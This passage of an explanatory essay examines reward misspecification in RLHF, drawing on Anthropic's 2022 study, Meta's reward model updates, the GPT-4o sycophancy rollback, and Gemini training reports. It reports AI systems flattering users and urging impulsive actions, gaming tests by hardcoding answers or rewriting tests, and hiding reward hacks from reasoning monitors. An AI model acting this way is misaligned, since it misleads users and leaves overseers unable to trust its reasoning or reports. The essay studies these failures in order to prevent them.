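| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Reward model accuracy was 10 to 16 points lower on the next batch than on the latest batch in the training data. When annotators held live conversations with the model instead, accuracy on future batches was only 50–55%, barely better than guessing. Some of the decline may have come from changes in users, prompts or the selection of conversations rather than the new versions' answers. Training on a new batch restored accuracy on that batch without much loss on the old ones, which is a good reason to pool the data. Nie and colleagues credit this partly to keeping their annotator guidelines consistent.

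Fresh prompts mattered as well as fresh comparisons. Meta ran reinforcement learning twice from the same starting model, once with prompts from conversations with the latest version and once with prompts from earlier versions. The newer prompts led to 10.6% more engagement per active user. Anthropic's two test policies also differed in their prompts, so this result makes it more plausible that prompts contributed to the difference between them.

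Regular updates did not prevent overoptimization. The reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12's answers higher than those of the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons, compared with the 50–65% typical of successful versions. A second reward model, trained on conversations with internal testers, scored them higher in only 43.7%. Engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also risen sharply in versions 11 and 12. The disagreement between the two reward models was a useful warning here, perhaps because they had learned from different conversations rather than from two halves of one data set.

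Meta responded by limiting how hard it optimized. It now treats a win rate above 65%, as measured by its own reward model, as a sign of trouble and aims for about 60%. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. The threshold is based on eight public releases and one clear failure, so it may not suit other models.

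## Whether larger models and later systems removed reward misspecification

Repeated feedback reduces overoptimization, but a developer has to pay for new comparisons each time the policy changes. Parts of the 2022 study suggest that a large enough reward model might be reliable without repeated feedback, which would make much of that expense unnecessary.

### The argument from scale

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

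1. Larger reward models predict people's choices more accurately.
2. Policies find it harder to exploit larger reward models.
3. So at some size, a high reward reliably means a good answer.

Bai and colleagues never say in those terms that larger models remove reward misspecification, but they do write, "Behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability". They add that larger models are more capable, learn from fewer examples and forget less of their earlier training. Two of their results fit this view. RLHF made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters worse at standard language tests, a loss the researchers call an alignment tax. After RLHF, their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better on the same tests when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about as well as before when it contained some. The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness was also milder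 in larger preference models.

The researchers are less confident elsewhere in the paper. They were generally concerned that their techniques align a model only "on the surface". RLHF made the models' text more positive about every racial and religious group, which doesn't necessarily mean less bias, and the trained models' gender biases closely tracked those of the language models they started from. The researchers also looked mainly at average behaviour and left worst-case behaviour for later. After seeing the "gaol" answer, they were convinced that raters stop penalizing errors that are subtle enough.

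There is good evidence that larger reward models are more accurate, although the gain is small, at about 5.8 percentage points for 4,000 times the parameters. There is also good evidence that they are more robust, mainly from OpenAI's experiments with a gold reward model, but those experiments enlarged the reward model while keeping the policy the same size. In practice, developers enlarge both, so the result depends on whether reward models become robust faster than policies become good at exploiting them.

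The evidence is mixed on whether larger models remove reward misspecification. Gao and colleagues saw little difference between two policy sizes. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues in which, across a set of simulated environments, more capable agents were more likely to exploit a faulty reward. Anthropic's own runs used a policy and preference model of equal size, and scaling both together did not remove the problem. Scores from the train and test preference models diverged at every size up to 52 billion parameters.

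Extending these trends to much larger models is also risky. RLHF hurt performance on language tests in the study's smaller models but improved it in the larger ones, and Bai and colleagues warn that anyone who had tested only small models could have drawn the wrong conclusion. Conclusions drawn at 52 billion parameters could likewise be wrong for much larger models.

Some researchers expect larger models to exploit misspecified rewards more. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose the "proxy compression hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, a reward compresses many qualities, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, into one number, so very different answers can get the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated one might both score 5. If the fabricated proof is easier to produce, training will favour it, and a more capable policy will find more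 such shortcuts.

This explains why a stronger policy might exploit a fixed reward more. The explanation is less convincing when the reward model grows too, since a larger one may be able to tell the two proofs apart. Wang and colleagues name limited model capacity as one cause of the compression. Scale reduces that cause but not the others they name, such as checks that record only whether an answer passed.

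### What a better predictor learns

Both premises are about how well a reward model matches people's choices. Even if they are true, the conclusion about good answers follows only with the further premise that those choices express what the designers want.

Scale clearly helps with one of the three sources of misspecification, estimation error. A reward model that is larger or trained on more data gives scores closer to the ones people's choices imply, even when those choices are wrong.

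The Bradley-Terry formula gives the size of this effect. If a share q of raters prefer answer A to answer B, a preference model with unlimited data and capacity will give A a lead of

r(A) − r(B) = ln(q / (1 − q))

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A, a polished falsehood, to answer B, a plain correction. A small preference model that can't distinguish such answers scores them equally. A somewhat better model predicts that 55% of raters will pick A and scores it 0.20 points higher than B. A model that correctly predicts 60% scores A 0.41 points higher. On pairs like this, improving the preference model raises both its held-out accuracy, from 50% to 60%, and the falsehood's reward relative to the correction.

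The same mechanism helps when raters are right. The 2022 study's gains on TruthfulQA, for instance, grew with model size. Casper and colleagues report that sycophancy can get worse as models grow, though they say it is unclear how much of it RLHF causes. One would expect both findings if better predictors pass on whatever raters reward.

Making a preference model larger doesn't fix a badly defined task. Even if a large model recognizes harmful requests well, the red-teaming comparisons still train it to score a curt refusal as the best reply.

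Asking people only which answer is better can distort the reward. In an example from Casper and colleagues, answers of type A are always worth 1 to the rater. Answers of type B are worth 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% the rater overlooks their value and treats them as worth 0. The rater therefore picks A 60% of the time. If nothing in the text reveals which B answers the rater will undervalue, a perfect preference model scores A 0.41 points above B, although B is worth at least 4 on average. Ratings of *how much* better an answer is could reveal B's higher average value. Anthropic collected such ratings but made little use of them.

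### Whether better labels rescue the argument

A defender of scale can reply that developers don't have to keep the 2022 labels. They can train and pay raters better, give them reference material, have an AI model point out possible errors, or write down principles and have a model apply them. Anthropic and OpenAI both made their models less evasive by changing which responses they rewarded.

This is a good reply. A rater is unlikely to notice the invented Latin in the "gaol" answer, but if an AI assistant flags the word, the rater can look it up in a minute. A larger model should be better at flagging errors, so scale can improve the labels as well as the reward model's fit to them.

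Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. More pay and time would not have been enough in that case. Help from an assistant might have been enough, but the labels would then depend partly on the assistant.

If an AI model replaces the human raters, the reward inherits that model's errors. Wang and colleagues point out that the policy is then trained towards one model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots and preferences in wording. Hossain and colleagues found that strong models make many of the same mistakes, so a second AI judge may miss the first one's errors. Written principles help most when the task is badly defined, because a developer can read and correct them. They help less if the judge can't determine whether an answer satisfies them.

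The revised argument is that scale plus better labels can make a reward trustworthy. This is more plausible than the original argument, but it no longer follows from the size trends that Bai and colleagues measured, because they used the same kind of crowdworker choices at every model size. Someone also has to check the improved labels against something other than approval.

### The GPT-4o update

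In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after relying too much on approval. It had finished releasing the update on April 25. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes a chatbot that uncritically praised virtually any idea, including harmful ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

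OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

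A small invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the primary signal has weight w and user ratings have the rest, the honest answer's lead is

0.6w − 0.3(1 − w) = 0.9w − 0.3

| Weight of the primary signal | Honest answer's lead |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (before the update) | +0.15 |
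| 0.4 (after one change) | +0.06 |
| 0.3 (after two changes) | −0.03 |

Honesty still earns more reward than flattery after either change alone, but flattery earns more after both. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though neither signal has become less accurate.

OpenAI's checks before release mostly failed to detect the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called that decision wrong.

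The user trial could hardly have caught the error, because its measures included the same thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. Only the expert testers, who used a different standard, flagged a problem. Casper and colleagues had warned two years earlier that when human approval is both the training signal and the test, the two tend to fail together. Anthropic's test PMs had the same weakness in 2022, since they were trained on data from the same raters as the train PMs.

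In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This suggests the failure was mainly in how the task was defined. A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer at that moment, and a larger reward model would only have predicted that reaction more accurately.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal, because the update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and no version that left out only that signal is available for comparison. OpenAI called its own explanation an early assessment. But the incident does show that three years after the Anthropic study, a leading developer could still release a model with a visibly misspecified reward in a product with 500 million weekly users.

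### Rewards from automatic checks

Developers now also train models with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result, such as the answer to a mathematics problem or code that has to pass tests. This removes the need for raters, who can miss a well-written error, and for a reward model that estimates preferences from a limited number of comparisons. However, a model may still pass the check without doing the task.

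Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts any list of numbers, and the reward is 1 if the program sorts three test lists correctly. A program that stores the three sorted lists and prints the right one gets full reward. The check has made no error, since the program does pass. Using a hundred test lists, or generating new lists each time, would make this trick useless. This setup has no reward model, so the problem can't be fixed by making the reward model more accurate.

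Wang and colleagues add that checking the final answer rewards a lucky guess with an invented justification as much as sound reasoning. A model acting as an agent may have other ways to game the reward, such as rewriting the tests.

| Source of the reward | Example | Errors that a larger reward model doesn't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | The 2022 preference models | Raters' mistakes and badly chosen questions |
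| Product users | GPT-4o's thumbs ratings | Liking an answer that does no lasting good |
| A language model | The harmlessness judgments in *Constitutional AI* | Gaps in the principles and the judge's blind spots |
| Automatic checks | Tests for a program | Whatever the check leaves out |

The 2022 findings apply directly only to the first row, and fairly closely to the second. Calibration and the change in accuracy with the number of comparisons can be measured for a preference model, but these measurements have no counterpart for a program that runs tests. So a report that a model cheated on a coding task in 2026 neither confirms nor contradicts what Bai and colleagues found about preference models, though it supports the broader claim that strongly trained models learn to exploit the gaps in whatever reward is used.

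Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon model tried to game its grading in rare cases during training, but did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it to do so.

In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google also described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's use of words associated with reward hacking fell by 61% during training, while features of its solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed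 roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11 to 46. The number it did mention fell from 89 to 80, so anyone who monitored the run by reading that reasoning would have thought cheating was becoming rarer.

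The penalty was itself a misspecified reward. Google wanted fewer shortcuts, but the model could avoid part of the penalty by no longer mentioning them. The word "solutions" suggests that the tasks had checkable answers, so the rest of the reward probably came from automatic checks rather than people. The same mistake would be just as easy to make with human raters if they read a model's reasoning and marked it down for admitting to a shortcut.

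More encouragingly, Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. Such a decline would show that the problem doesn't have to get worse with each generation, as the proxy compression hypothesis might suggest. It wouldn't show that size was responsible, since developers also change their training tasks, rewards and checks between models.

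### A limit of the method or an engineering problem

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better methods could solve within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which would require a method that is no longer RLHF. They describe the boundary as soft. The list below gives some of their classifications, with the source of misspecification for each problem.

| Problem | Source | Classification |
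|---|---|---|
| Raters make careless mistakes | Human choices | Tractable |
| Raters can't see all the relevant information | Human choices | Tractable |
| People can't judge difficult tasks well | Human choices | Fundamental |
| Answers can mislead raters | Human choices | Fundamental |
| One reward has to represent people who disagree | Human choices | Fundamental |
| The reward model generalizes wrongly from correct labels | Estimation | Fundamental |
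| The policy learns a wrong goal from a correct reward | None (a policy fault) | Fundamental |

The sixth row conflicts most directly with the argument from scale, which holds that estimation errors will disappear. Casper and colleagues reply that several reward functions can fit even unlimited data. For instance, if the preferred answer in every pair is both more accurate and more polite, the comparisons can't show which quality people cared about. A larger model may guess better, but the data don't ensure that it will. Comparisons between a rude, accurate answer and a polite, false one would settle the matter, so this problem seems less fundamental if developers can find out which comparisons are missing. Collecting fresh feedback on answers from new policies is one way to find them.

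A "fundamental" problem is one that RLHF alone won't solve, though it need not be severe or insoluble. Adding an automatic fact-checker to the reward might count as going beyond RLHF. Casper and colleagues recommend using several safety measures that fail in different ways, so that one catches what another misses. They admit such measures may be hard to find, because many of RLHF's problems are common to machine learning in general.

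Others see the same failures as manageable with ordinary engineering. Bai and colleagues were optimistic that their techniques were a reasonable approach to helpfulness and harmlessness at 2022 capability levels, and they expected the best further methods to come from work on real systems. After the sycophancy incident, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to its expert testers' impressions. Meta's cap on how far its reward model's win rate may rise is a similar practical fix.

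Two cases partly support this view. OpenAI noticed the GPT-4o problem within days and could go back to an older model. Meta detected its failed version from a fall in engagement. But both errors were obvious once enough people used the models. A reward that slightly favours plausible mistakes about medieval Latin would cause neither an outcry nor a fall in engagement.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether developers can find important errors without relying on the approval they train on. They might check code by running many more tests, but it is hard to say how they could independently check advice about a marriage or a career. OpenAI says that people increasingly ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

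### A wrong goal from a correct reward

A third group of researchers thinks the greater danger is goal misgeneralization. Even if every reward in training is correct, a policy may learn a goal that only happened to coincide with high reward. Casper and colleagues cite Shah and colleagues (2022), who describe a scenario in which a system trained with RLHF comes to pursue the process that gives out rewards instead of the intended goal.

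Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralization among several closely related names for reward hacking. It is better to distinguish the two, because correcting the reward can fix reward hacking but not goal misgeneralization.

The 2022 results can't settle this, because a policy that has learned to help the user can look the same in training as one that has learned to write whatever a grader would score highly. If the rewards are correct and every training answer gets one, both policies write the same answers and earn the same reward. They may differ only later, for example when a message makes it clear that nobody will grade the reply.

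The study measures robustness with the PM score, the KL divergence, the test PM's score and the Elo score from human raters. All four depend on the answers a policy gives to the test prompts and on their probabilities, so they will be identical for two policies that give the same answers to those prompts with the same probabilities. The train and test PM scores could therefore agree throughout training, and human raters could confirm every predicted gain, whichever of the two goals the policy had learned.

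The failures that Bai and colleagues did find don't support the theory either. Showing that a policy learned a wrong goal from a correct reward requires a correct reward, and theirs was faulty. When one of their policies recommends therapy to every unhappy user, the faulty reward is enough to explain it. The researchers recognized this distinction, describing their robustness failures as a kind of reward hacking and separately noting that policies trained with reinforcement learning could generalize in other dangerous ways.

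In a side experiment that bears more directly on the question, Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models that had been finetuned on Python code, using conversations that contained hardly any programming. The larger models still became better at programming, so some of what they learned carried over to a new kind of task. But when the prompt included faulty code, the RLHF models did no better than they had before RLHF. Bai and colleagues had hoped that a fully aligned model would try to write correct code regardless. The models may have been continuing the faulty style instead of trying to help, or they may just have been unable to spot the faults.

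To tell whether a model writes faulty code because of a lack of ability, a wrong reward or a wrong goal, researchers would need a model that has shown it can find the faults when asked, and a prompt that contains the faults without mentioning them. If the model then wrote faulty code, lack of ability would be a poor explanation. To blame a wrong goal rather than a wrong reward, the researchers would also need to know that training had never rewarded faulty code, which is easier to establish with thorough automatic tests than with a preference model.
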